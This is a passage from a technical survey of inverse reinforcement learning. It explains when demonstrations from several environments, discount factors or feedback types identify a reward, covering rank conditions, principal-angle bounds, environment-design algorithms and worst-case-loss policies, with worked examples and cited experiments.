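Restricting the form of the reward helps only if the restriction is right. Observing behaviour in a second environment can narrow down the possible rewards without assuming a particular form. Suppose a driver always brakes early, either from fear of a collision or from dislike of hard braking. Recordings from one car fit both explanations. If the same driver gets a car with better brakes and starts braking later, fear of a collision becomes the better explanation, because a driver who only disliked hard braking would have no reason to change.

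Behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to shaping terms specific to that environment. If the demonstrators in two environments share the same true reward, their combined behaviour rules out any change to the learned reward unless it is shaping in both environments.

### The two rooms with both sets of doors

Before the doors changed places, every potential $c$ explained the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose the observer also watches a demonstrator with the same reward after the swap. Under the reward with potential $c$, "right" is now worth $0.9(1-c)$ and "left" is worth $0.9c$. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with $\lambda=1$, the log-odds of going right are therefore

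$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{right}\mid S)}{\pi(\text{left}\mid S)}=0.9(1-c)-0.9c=0.9(1-2c)$$

The demonstrator goes right 71% of the time, a log-odds of 0.9. Only $c=0$ gives this value, so the reward that failed after the swap no longer fits the demonstrator's behaviour.

The observer could also have put potentials on S and R. To cover every case at once, write down what each environment reveals about the four entries in the table:

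$$r(\text{left})-r(\text{right})+0.9\big(r(L)-r(R)\big)=0.9$$

$$r(\text{right})-r(\text{left})+0.9\big(r(L)-r(R)\big)=0.9$$

Adding the equations shows that L is worth 1 more than R, and subtracting them shows that the demonstrator doesn't prefer either door. The observer still can't detect a bonus that applies to both doors or to both rooms. This bonus is harmless as long as every episode passes through one door and one room, but it could matter in a target environment where the agent can stay outside.

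A strictly optimal demonstrator reveals much less. Its choice of "right" after the swap shows only that $0.9(1-2c)$ isn't negative, so $c$ is at most one half. A learner could settle on $c=0.4$, which gives a reward of 0.36 for choosing "left" in S and 0.6 in L, and predicts the correct door in both environments. Suppose that in a third environment "left" leads to L 25% of the time and "right" leads there 75% of the time. The learned reward values "left" at 0.495 and "right" at 0.405, so the agent goes left and its expected true return is 0.45 lower than if it had gone right.

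Even in the soft-optimal case, the observer has to know how error-prone each demonstrator is. If the second demonstrator has $\lambda=2$ but the observer assumes $\lambda=1$, the log-odds after the swap are 0.45 and the observer concludes that $c=0.25$. This reward fits both sets of recordings perfectly, but it includes a preference for the left-hand door that neither demonstrator has.

### When two environments are enough

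Cao and colleagues give a general condition under which the behaviour of two soft-optimal demonstrators with the same reward, one in each of two environments, determines that reward up to a constant. As in the rank test for transfer, let $M_i$ be the matrix that turns a function $v$ of the state into a shaping term for environment $i$. The environments must be "value-distinguishing", which means that $M_1w_1=M_2w_2$ holds only when at least one of the functions $w_1$ and $w_2$ is constant. The only shaping terms the environments share are then constants.

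The only other outcome the theorem allows is that no single reward explains both policies. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the two policies give $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns. For 18 states and five actions, that is 90 equations in 36 unknowns, so if the demonstrators had different rewards, the equations would almost always have no solution. The two-room example has too few equations for this check, so the wrong value of $\lambda$ went unnoticed.

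The definition of value-distinguishing environments is hard to check directly, because it concerns all possible functions $w_1$ and $w_2$. Rolland and colleagues turned it into a calculation. Each demonstrator's policy gives a formula for the same reward, so the two formulas must agree:

$$\lambda\log\pi_1+M_1v_1=\lambda\log\pi_2+M_2v_2$$

The unknowns are the two value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$. Moving them to one side gives a linear system, which a computer can solve by least squares, and substituting $v_1$ back into the left-hand formula gives the reward. One direction always remains free, because adding a constant to every reward changes neither policy. The data therefore identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

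$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}M_1&M_2\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

This is equivalent to Cao and colleagues' condition. It extends to more demonstrators, with each additional one adding a block of rows and columns.

Rolland and colleagues checked the rank condition on 100 sets of randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35 every time, as identification requires. Random transition probabilities make the condition easy to meet, since every action has a different effect in every state. Their gridworld, with 100 squares and four actions, is a harder test because an agent can reach only neighbouring squares. Moves took the agent to a random neighbouring square instead of the intended one 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. The rank condition held, and the algorithm recovered a reward that included different penalties for moving in different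 directions.

Rolland and colleagues suggest that both sets of recordings could come from one demonstrator whose environment changes over time, as an investor's does, provided that the reward stays the same and the demonstrator adapts to each change.

### One environment, two levels of patience

Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough if they have different discount factors. In the two-room example before the swap, a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 has log-odds of 0.9 for going left, while one with a discount factor of 0.5 has log-odds of 0.5. The discount factor doesn't affect the immediate reward for choosing a door, so the difference of 0.4 in log-odds must come from the rooms. Dividing this by the difference in discount factors, which is also 0.4, shows that L is worth 1 more than R.

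In general, a change to the reward can stay hidden from both demonstrators only if $M_1v_1=M_2v_2$. When the environments share the same dynamics, this equation becomes

$$v_1(s)-v_2(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(\gamma_1v_1(s')-\gamma_2v_2(s')\big)$$

for every action $a$. The left-hand side doesn't mention the action. The function $\gamma_1v_1-\gamma_2v_2$ must therefore have the same expected value in the next state whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property, the two demonstrators identify the reward up to a constant. The gridworld meets this condition, which is also the one for state-only rewards, but the delivery van doesn't. The observer also has to know both discount factors, which researchers usually assume rather than measure.

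### What no number of environments can reveal

In the windy gridworld, no number of demonstrators could reveal a bonus for a wind that the agent can't influence, for the reason given in Rolland and colleagues' proof.

Take a bonus of 1 for every step that begins in a north wind, and suppose the wind blows from the north 25% of the time, independently at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, set $v$ to 3.25 in every state with a north wind and to 2.25 in every other state. The average of $v$ in the next state is then 2.5, whatever the agent does, and

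$$3.25-0.9\times2.5=1,\qquad 2.25-0.9\times2.5=0$$

The bonus is therefore a shaping term. It is also one in a second environment where the wind blows from the north half the time, with $v$ equal to 5.5 and 4.5. Every environment has a suitable $v$ as long as the agent can't influence the wind, so no demonstrator's behaviour can determine the bonus.

The proof gives one free number for each value of the exogenous variable, and the overall constant is one of these. The Strebulaev-Whited investment model has 247 free numbers besides the constant. Its 20 productivity levels therefore account for 19 of them, and the other 228 come from further shaping terms that the two source environments share. Capital responds to investment in the same way in both environments, so the second source adds less information than it might.

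### Why passing the rank test is not enough

The theorems assume that the observer knows the dynamics and the policies exactly. Rolland and colleagues deal with errors in the dynamics by looking at the singular values of $(M_1\;\;M_2)$, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the constant, and the rank condition holds if the second smallest is above zero. If the estimated transition matrices are each within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, the true environments pass the test whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is greater than

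$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$$

For the gridworld, this is about $2.5\varepsilon$. Their sampling bound implies that reaching $\varepsilon=0.1$ with 95% confidence takes about 4.5 million sampled transitions per action in each environment, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a real road.

Errors in the policies are more serious, because demonstrations are usually harder to collect than simulated transitions. Cao and colleagues had already warned that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward unless the linear system is well conditioned, meaning that its largest singular value isn't many times its second smallest.

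The two-state example of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows how severe this problem can be, even though the two sources pass the rank test. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first source, the agent moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 whichever action it takes, so the demonstrator picks each action half the time under both the true reward and its negative.

In the second source, the probability of moving to state 0 is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it to $0.25+\beta$. A demonstrator who likes state 1 slightly prefers the other action. At $\beta=0.01$, the demonstrator chooses this other action 50.2% of the time, compared with 49.8% under the reversed reward. The observer would need about 190,000 decisions in state 0 to tell the two rewards apart reliably.

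The loss from following the reversed reward depends on the target environment. It is about 1.1 in the target described earlier, where the agent can stay in state 1 or leave it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a loss of about 4.81, but that figure matches a slightly different target from the one in their formula. In the target that matches, the agent can never leave state 1 and chooses only whether to wait in state 0. At each step there, it leaves state 0 with a probability of 79% under the true reward but only 4% under the reversed reward, which loses about 30% of the best achievable value.

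### A guarantee that depends on the angle

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with the second principal angle, $\theta_2$, between the shaping terms of the two source environments. The first angle is always zero because the environments share constant shaping terms, so the second measures how close they come to sharing any others. It is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

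Suppose both demonstrators are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward. The transfer loss in *any* target environment with the same states, actions and discount factor is then at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are the same kind of constants as in the bound for one source. That bound required the source to resemble the target, while this one requires the two sources to differ from each other.

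Geometrically, near-optimality in the first source confines the learned reward to a narrow strip around the true one, as in the proof for one source. The strip runs in the direction of that source's shaping terms. The second source gives another strip, and the learned reward must lie where the two overlap. This overlap is small if the strips cross at a wide angle, but long if they are nearly parallel, and a reward at its far end can then be very wrong. If each strip extends a distance $d$ on either side of the true reward, the far end is at most $d/\sin(\theta_2/2)$ from it. The loss grows with the square of this distance, which is why the sine is squared.

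The table applies this to the two-state example with $\lambda=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9. The last column gives the number of decisions in state 0 that an observer must see to distinguish the true reward from the reversed one with about 97.5% reliability.

| $\beta$ | Second principal angle | Chooses the action more likely to reach state 1 (true reward) | The same, under the reversed reward | Decisions needed |
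|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 36° | 71% | 23% | fewer than 20 |
| 0.1 | 3.8° | 52.4% | 47.6% | about 1,700 |
| 0.01 | 0.37° | 50.2% | 49.8% | about 190,000 |

Every row passes the rank test. When the angle is small, making it ten times smaller multiplies the amount of data by about a hundred.

### How much data the guarantee asks for

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm looks for a reward that makes every demonstrator nearly optimal. It starts with an arbitrary reward. In each round, it computes a nearly soft-optimal policy for the current reward in each source environment, then compares how often this policy and the demonstrator take each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. It raises an action's reward in states where the demonstrator takes it more often than the policy, and lowers it in states where the demonstrator takes it less often. After many rounds, it returns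 the average of all the rewards it has tried.

With $K$ demonstrators, the number of recordings needed from each is

$$N=\frac{128\,K\log(6nk/\delta)}{\hat\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. The formula assumes that the absolute values in the reward table add up to at most 1. For two demonstrators on a grid of 36 squares with four actions, $\hat\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ require about 250,000 recordings from each, and the loop has to run about 100,000 times. Halving $\hat\varepsilon$ quadruples both numbers.

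However, an $\hat\varepsilon$ of 0.1 is far too large for the transfer guarantee, because $1/(\eta\sigma)$ is enormous. With Shannon entropy, which the usual soft-optimal model uses, this constant grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, and also as $\lambda$ shrinks and the demonstrator makes fewer mistakes. Even with two states, two actions, $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the formula multiplies $\hat\varepsilon$ by more than $10^{16}$, whatever the angle. Guaranteeing a transfer loss of 0.1 would take more than $10^{37}$ recordings.

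Fewer than 20 decisions were enough to reject the reversed reward when $\beta$ was 0.75. That test compared only two candidate rewards, but the gap between this number and the bound still suggests that the bound's constants are far too pessimistic for ordinary cases. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that the bound covers the worst case and leave open how far it can be improved. The bound is more useful for comparing pairs of source environments than for deciding how much data to collect.

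The constants are much smaller if the demonstrator's randomness follows Tsallis entropy, an alternative measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. They then grow polynomially instead of exponentially, because such a demonstrator takes bad actions more often and so reveals more about them. However, an engineer can't choose how people make mistakes. If the demonstrators depart from the assumed model, the resulting error adds to $\hat\varepsilon$, and more recordings don't reduce it.

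### The wind experiment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the role of the angle on a grid of 36 squares, where wind pushes the agent one extra square with probability $\beta$. One demonstrator acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind of the same strength. The wind direction is fixed within each environment and isn't part of the state, unlike in Rolland and colleagues' windy gridworld, so the reward can't include a bonus for a north wind.

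They tried wind strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, with $10^3$, $10^4$, $10^5$ and $10^6$ 100-step recordings from each demonstrator. For each of ten trials, they created a true reward by assigning 1 or −1 at random to ten state-action pairs. They then used the learned rewards in two new environments. One had a south wind of strength 1. The other had no wind but rotated the controls, so that pressing "up" moved the agent right and pressing "right" moved it down.

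Stronger winds increased the angle between the two sources. With a larger angle, the learned rewards were closer to the true ones and the transfer loss was lower in both new environments, especially the one with rotated controls. More recordings also brought the learned reward closer to the true one. When the angle was small, the learned reward depended heavily on the random reward the algorithm started from, which suggests that the data had little influence on parts of it.

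The experiment supports the theorem's main prediction under favourable conditions, with exactly soft-optimal demonstrators and an algorithm that was given $\lambda$. It also confirms that learning an unrestricted reward table takes a lot of data. The largest runs used 100 million recorded decisions per demonstrator to learn 144 numbers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to overfitting, because the algorithm fits the observed frequency of every action in every state, including chance variation. They suggest reducing the number of free parameters in the reward.

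### Faster learning with known features

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of recordings. Halving the squared error therefore takes twice as much data. In the 2024 analysis, $\hat\varepsilon$ and therefore the bound on the transfer loss fell only as $1/\sqrt N$, so halving the bound took four times as much data. The new result also drops the assumption that every policy visits every state often enough.

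This doesn't remove the problem of nearly parallel environments, because the 2026 theorem concerns a single environment and weights each error by how strongly it affects behaviour there. An error that barely affects the demonstrator's choices gets little weight, even if it would matter a lot in another environment. Villin and colleagues prove a similar $1/N$ rate for the transfer loss itself when the learner can choose which environments to observe.

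### More data or a different environment

An engineer with two possible source environments can compare them before recording any behaviour. The comparison requires only their dynamics, which the engineer can estimate by trying every action in every state, ideally in a simulator. With $U_1$ and $U_2$ built as before, the second-largest singular value of $U_1^{\top}U_2$ is the cosine of $\theta_2$.

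The engineer then checks whether the angle is larger than the error in estimating it. The error in its sine is at most the combined error in the two estimated transition matrices, multiplied by the same factor as in the earlier bound on $\sin\theta_{\max}$. That factor is 45 for a grid of 100 squares with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, so errors of 0.001 in each environment could account for an angle of about 5°. If the estimated angle is 3°, the engineer needs better estimates of the dynamics before concluding that the environments differ in a useful way.

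If the angle is zero, more demonstrations from the same two environments can't identify the reward. These environments may still be enough for the intended target, which the engineer can check with the rank test for transfer. If they aren't, the engineer needs demonstrations from an environment where actions have different effects.

If the angle is small but positive, one can either collect more data or find a better environment. The amount of data needed grows roughly with the inverse square of a small angle, so moving from 2° to 10° reduces the number of recordings needed by a factor of about 25. The theoretical constants are too large to give a useful estimate of the actual number. It is more practical to invent a few plausible rewards, simulate demonstrators for them in both environments, and see how many recordings the algorithm needs before its learned rewards work in the target environment.

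## Choosing which environments to observe

Changing an environment is often much easier than recording someone in it. Villin and colleagues give the examples of a driving simulator, which can vary the road conditions, and a robotics lab, which can vary the mass of the objects a robot handles. Each demonstration, however, takes a skilled person's time. Engineers in this position can treat the choice of environments as experiment design, where each environment is an experiment and the demonstrator's behavior in it is the result.

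### If any environment is possible

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) first considers an experimenter who can set the dynamics at will. If the reward depends only on the state and the demonstrator is strictly optimal, a few well-chosen environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant and a change of scale, unless the demonstrator is indifferent between all states.

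The first of the method's two stages finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs the states and lets the demonstrator either stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. The demonstrator settles in the better state, or in either one if they are equally good. A single environment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, as in a knockout tournament. A second tournament finds the worst state.

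In the second stage, the best and worst states become traps that the demonstrator can't leave. In every other state $s$, the demonstrator can either stay forever or take a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha_s$ and to the best state otherwise. Taking the gamble shows that

$$r(s)\;\le\;\alpha_s\,r_{\min}+(1-\alpha_s)\,r_{\max}$$

and staying shows the reverse. The experimenter adjusts $\alpha_s$ and tries again, halving the range of possible values each time. Every state has its own $\alpha_s$, so all the searches run in parallel. With $d$ states and a desired accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the number of environments grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1% of the gap between best and worst, about 20 are enough: seven for each tournament and six for the gambles.

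Strictly optimal behaviour still gives only inequalities, but here the experimenter decides where each threshold falls. This requires very strange environments, in which a driver could stay at any point on the road forever or enter a lottery to be somewhere else. Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic and go on to consider an experimenter who chooses from a fixed set of environments.

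### Choosing from a menu

If the rewards have known upper and lower limits, those that fit the behaviour so far occupy a finite volume, and each new experiment removes part of it. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. For each available environment, the experimenter calculates the least volume that the demonstrator's behaviour could remove under any reward that is still possible, then picks the environment where this minimum is largest.

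This greedy rule is nearly as good as the best possible strategy. If the best strategy is guaranteed to remove a certain volume with $n$ environments, the greedy rule comes within $\varepsilon$ of that volume after $n\ln(V/\varepsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is the starting volume. For example, if the best strategy uses five environments, the greedy rule needs about 23 to come within $0.01V$ of the same guaranteed volume.

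The proof depends on diminishing returns. An experiment can't rule out a reward that an earlier one has already ruled out, so an environment never removes more volume by coming later. If $n$ environments together would close the gap between the volume removed so far and the best strategy's guarantee, at least one of them must close at least $1/n$ of it by itself. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each round multiplies the gap by at most $1-1/n$. After $B$ rounds the gap is at most $Ve^{-B/n}$, which gives the formula.

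Amin and Singh tested the rule on a grid of 100 squares where the experimenter could put up walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Finding the exact greedy choice would have taken too much computation, so in each round they compared ten random mazes using 1,000 sampled rewards. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy rule had reached that level after 16 mazes. Even the best of 100 mazes, used alone, left an error above 5.

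### When the tasks arrive on their own

An assistant that works for someone over many months usually can't choose its tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the reward in each task is the sum of a known task reward and the person's own reward, which is unknown and stays the same across tasks. For example, the task might reward a car for parking in a space, while the driver also wants to avoid boxing in the neighbouring cars. In each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than $\varepsilon$ per step, it counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the right behaviour.

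The agent keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. After a mistake, it knows that the demonstrated behaviour is better than its own under the true reward, although the central reward rated it no better. The true reward must therefore lie on a particular side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards the other half and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the rest. If the reward has $d$ unknown entries, this multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. The volume can't shrink forever, because no cut ever removes a reward whose entries are all within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true ones. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most

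$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

however many tasks arrive and in whatever order. With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary who chooses the tasks can force a number of mistakes proportional to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ on any algorithm.

The agent may make few mistakes without ever identifying the reward. If the same task arrives every day, it can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, while knowing very little about what the person wants. This does no harm until an unfamiliar task arrives and the agent gets it wrong. The guarantee allows such mistakes to happen in real use and relies on the person noticing them. If a demonstration is a single trajectory, the person also has to start it from the state where the agent went wrong, because an attempt from the beginning might never reach that state.

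### Looking for the environment where the reward would fail

Engineers would prefer to find these failures before deployment. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for a demonstration in the environment where they expect their current knowledge of the reward to serve them worst. They keep a probability distribution over rewards, update it after each demonstration, and choose the environment $P$ that solves

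$$\max_{P}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[V^{*}_{P}(r)-V^{\pi}_{P}(r)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the loss from following policy $\pi$ if the true reward is $r$.

In the two-room example, suppose the learner thinks every potential $c$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With the original doors, "left" is optimal under all these rewards, so the expected loss is zero and another demonstration would not help. With the doors swapped, the best action depends on $c$. The lowest expected loss the agent can achieve there is 0.225, so the rule selects that environment for a demonstration.

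This criterion matches the engineer's goal better than volume does, because it ignores disagreement about states that no good policy visits. If the largest expected loss on the menu falls to zero, the average of the remaining rewards gives an optimal policy in every environment on the menu. Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method with a maze that has three goals and some lava squares. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator always goes to the nearest goal and reveals nothing about the other two. By changing the maze between demonstrations, the algorithm located all three goals and most of the lava. The method has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs.

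### Curvature as information

Villin and colleagues give such a guarantee for soft-optimal demonstrators. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights $\theta$. An unrestricted reward table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair.

Let $V^*_P(\theta)$ be the best achievable value in environment $P$, including the entropy bonus. Its slope with respect to the weights gives the total amount of each feature that the optimal policy expects to collect. Its curvature therefore measures how quickly this behaviour changes as the weights change:

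$$H_P(\theta)=\nabla^2_\theta V^*_P(\theta)$$

For a small change $v$ in the weights, the curvature $v^\top H_Pv$ is large if the change visibly affects behaviour, and a few demonstrations are then enough to detect it. If the curvature is zero, as it is for potential shaping, no number of demonstrations in $P$ will reveal the change.

The same matrix determines the transfer loss, which in $P$ is about $\tfrac12u^\top H_Pu$ when the learned weights differ from the true ones by a small error $u$. An error is therefore easiest to detect in the environments where it would cause the most loss. In the two-room example with $\lambda=1$, the curvature with respect to $c$ is zero with the original doors and about 0.67 after the swap. An error of 0.1 in $c$ causes a loss of about 0.003 after the swap, and an error of 0.2 causes about four times as much.

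After $k$ rounds, the learner adds up the curvatures of the environments it has observed to get a matrix $H_k$. The information gain of an environment is

$$g_k(P)=\max_v\frac{v^\top H_Pv}{v^\top H_kv}$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions that at least one environment on the menu can reveal. The gain is large if $P$ would reveal a lot about some direction that previous demonstrations revealed little about. Villin and colleagues prove that the transfer loss in $P$ is at most $g_k(P)$ multiplied by a factor that is the same for every environment, so the learner should next observe the environment with the largest gain.

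The curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so the algorithm warms up by cycling through the whole menu. Once the estimated weights are accurate enough to give reliable curvatures, it switches to choosing the environment with the largest estimated gain.

### What the algorithm guarantees

After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the largest transfer loss on the menu is at most proportional to

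$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions that the menu can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related number that also accounts for randomness in the dynamics. The result requires that the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and that $m$ isn't too large.

The proof resembles the one for the greedy rule. Over $n$ rounds, the total information, measured by the logarithm of a determinant, can grow by only about $d_U\log n$, so the average gain per round is at most about $d_U\log n/n$. The algorithm always takes roughly the largest gain available, and gains only shrink as information accumulates, so after the last round no environment can add much more than this average.

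For cycling, the corresponding guarantee has the number of environments in place of $d_U$, because cycling keeps returning to environments that provide no new information. Active selection therefore has the better guarantee when there are many environments to choose from and the reward has few unknown directions.

For a target that isn't one of the available environments, the bound has a second term, proportional to $g_\perp(P)B^2$. The factor $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly behaviour in the target depends on directions that no available environment reveals, and $B$ is the largest size the weights can have. More demonstrations don't reduce this term, so the engineer has to add a different environment. If only one environment is available, the term plays the same role as the largest principal angle in the bound for a single source.

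The required warm-up is far too long for practical use. With the 100-step episodes and $\lambda = 0.05$ used in the experiments below, the condition for ending the warm-up would take at least 100 million rounds to meet. Villin and colleagues instead set the warm-up to a third of the available rounds. The theorem gives a reason to use the selection rule, but it doesn't cover the experiments. It also doesn't imply that active selection will beat cycling in these experiments, since both menus have fewer environments than the reward has unknown directions.

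### Ten random environments

In the first experiments, the learner chose among ten randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and five actions, and could ask for 100 demonstrations from a simulated soft-optimal demonstrator. When all ten environments revealed the same information about the reward, every method, including plain imitation, performed about equally well. Differences in performance appeared as the environments became more diverse.

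Villin and colleagues then tested the results in 1,000 environments that weren't on the menu. These had random transitions, unlike the deterministic environments on the menu. The table gives the largest loss in any of the new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly diverse" menus, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments. In the "unevenly diverse" menus, some environments were much more isolated than others.

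| Method | Evenly diverse menu | Unevenly diverse menu |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the menu | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Imitation trained to be robust across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

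On the evenly diverse menus, the choice of environment made little difference, and the active rule observed each environment about equally often. On the unevenly diverse menus, active selection without a warm-up reduced the loss by about a third compared with cycling. It concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to the others, and on the most isolated one, whose information wasn't available elsewhere.

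A reward learned in one environment did worse than plain imitation on both kinds of menu, contrary to the usual argument for learning a reward. This is likely because an agent that plans with a partly wrong reward optimizes for its errors as much as for the parts that are correct. Learning a reward was clearly better than imitation only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

The warm-up was unnecessary. On the unevenly diverse menus, spending a third of the rounds on it increased the loss across the menu by about 15%, and spending all of them on it, which amounts to cycling, roughly tripled the loss. Villin and colleagues describe a short warm-up as a safeguard against poor early estimates of the curvature.

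### One hundred mazes

The second experiment used menus of 100 mazes, each on a grid of 49 squares. The demonstrator earned a reward for waiting at any of three goals, which were in the same places in every maze, though the walls differed. Some mazes had almost no walls, and in about a third of all the mazes the walls cut off every goal.

Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. Villin and colleagues also tried choosing all the mazes before seeing any behaviour. This had worked fairly well in the random environments but did worse than cycling in the mazes, so there the learner needed to adapt its choices to the behaviour it had already seen.

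The active rule often picked unsolvable mazes. In a solvable maze, the demonstrator heads for a goal and waits there, which reveals little about the other squares. If walls cut off the goals but leave the rest of the maze open, a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses every action equally often. This shows that all reachable squares have the same reward, since any preference would make some actions more common. The learner can then rule out many false rewards at once.

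Kleine Buening and colleagues considered it an advantage that their rule generally avoids unsolvable environments, where they expected the regret to be close to zero. The maze result suggests that avoiding these environments can mean missing useful experiments, but that result depends heavily on the model of the demonstrator. A strictly optimal demonstrator with no goal in reach could do anything, including stand still. A real person might search for a way out or give up, and an algorithm that assumed soft optimality would wrongly infer a preference for particular squares from either response.

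### Choosing the type of feedback as well

An engineer can also choose which type of feedback to ask for in each environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares four types: demonstrations, comparisons of two trajectories, corrections of an agent's trajectory, and emergency stops. The paper assumes that people make no errors, so each piece of feedback gives one or more inequalities that the reward's weights must satisfy.

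Which type of feedback is most informative depends on how much of it there is. With five pieces of feedback in a small gridworld, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible rewards, because each one shows that the chosen actions are at least as good as every alternative along the way, while a comparison gives only one inequality. Larian and colleagues prove that with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set than demonstrations. At the motorway junction, for example, a judge can compare exits B and C even if the driver always takes exit A. This advantage may take a lot of feedback to appear. In a test with up to 20 pieces, comparisons came close to demonstrations but never overtook them.

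Larian and colleagues' algorithm first lists every distinct inequality that feedback in the training environments could provide. It then chooses environments greedily, each time adding the one that offers the most inequalities not yet covered, and chooses individual pieces of feedback the same way. They tested it on 50 gridworlds and 50 mazes with lava, keeping ten of each for evaluation. The learned reward led to no loss in the new gridworlds with any type of feedback, and the loss was close to zero in the new lava mazes. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback gave worse results throughout.

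Emergency stops were the weakest type of feedback, since a stop only compares halting with continuing along the same trajectory. In maps covering all 50 lava mazes, the average loss was 0.188 with stops and 0.000 with each of the other types. Stops also required feedback from 12 lava mazes on average, while demonstrations required between five and six. But when the feedback was chosen at random, stops did better than comparisons in the lava mazes. People stop an agent just before it enters the lava, whereas two random trajectories often touch the same amount of lava.

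These results show how much well-chosen feedback can achieve, but a learner couldn't run the algorithm, because it needs the true reward to determine which inequalities a person's answers would provide. It is designed for a teacher who already knows the reward and wants to convey it with as little feedback as possible.

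## Acting on the reward when some ambiguity remains

If the engineer can't collect more feedback, for example by using Villin and colleagues' rule to choose further environments, the agent has to act despite the remaining ambiguity. The remaining feasible rewards may have different optimal policies in the target environment, but the agent can follow only one policy.

Suppose a delivery robot learned its reward in a city where every street was paved. In the target environment, the shortest route crosses a surface that never appeared in the source, and going around it reduces the total reward by 1 point. Let $u$ be the reward for crossing. The recordings give no information about $u$, but the engineer assumes it lies between −10 and 10.

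### Taking any feasible reward

Most algorithms return one feasible reward, and the agent plans as if it were the true one. If the algorithm happens to return $u=0$, the robot crosses. If the surface is thin ice and the true $u$ is −10, the transfer loss is 9. With $u=-5$, which fits the recordings equally well, the robot would have gone round.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that there is no reason to expect a policy chosen this way to be good, and that the engineer gets no estimate of how much it could lose. An experiment by Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, also suggests the choice of reward matters. In 200 sets of randomly generated environments, picking a feasible reward at random produced better policies as data accumulated, but the improvement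 was slower than with three established selection rules. One of these rules picks the reward under which the demonstrator's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

### Minimising the worst-case loss

Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy whose loss is smallest under the least favourable feasible reward:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{P'}(r)-V^{\pi}_{P'}(r)\Big]$$

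Here $\mathcal R$ is the feasible set. The robot loses 9 by crossing if $u=-10$, and 11 by going round if $u=10$. If it can randomise, its best choice is to cross 55% of the time, which limits the expected loss to 4.95 whatever $u$ is.

The engineer can calculate this figure before deployment. Lazzati and Metelli call it the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. No policy can guarantee a loss below 4.95, so an engineer who finds that unacceptable must get more feedback or accept a weaker kind of assurance.

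The result depends heavily on the assumed limits. Raising the upper limit on $u$ from 10 to 100 makes the robot cross 92% of the time, even with no new information about the surface. Without limits, every policy can have an infinite worst-case loss, as a three-action example in Lazzati and Metelli's paper on reward centroids shows. The calculation is also hard in large environments, because finding the worst reward for a given policy means maximising a convex function.

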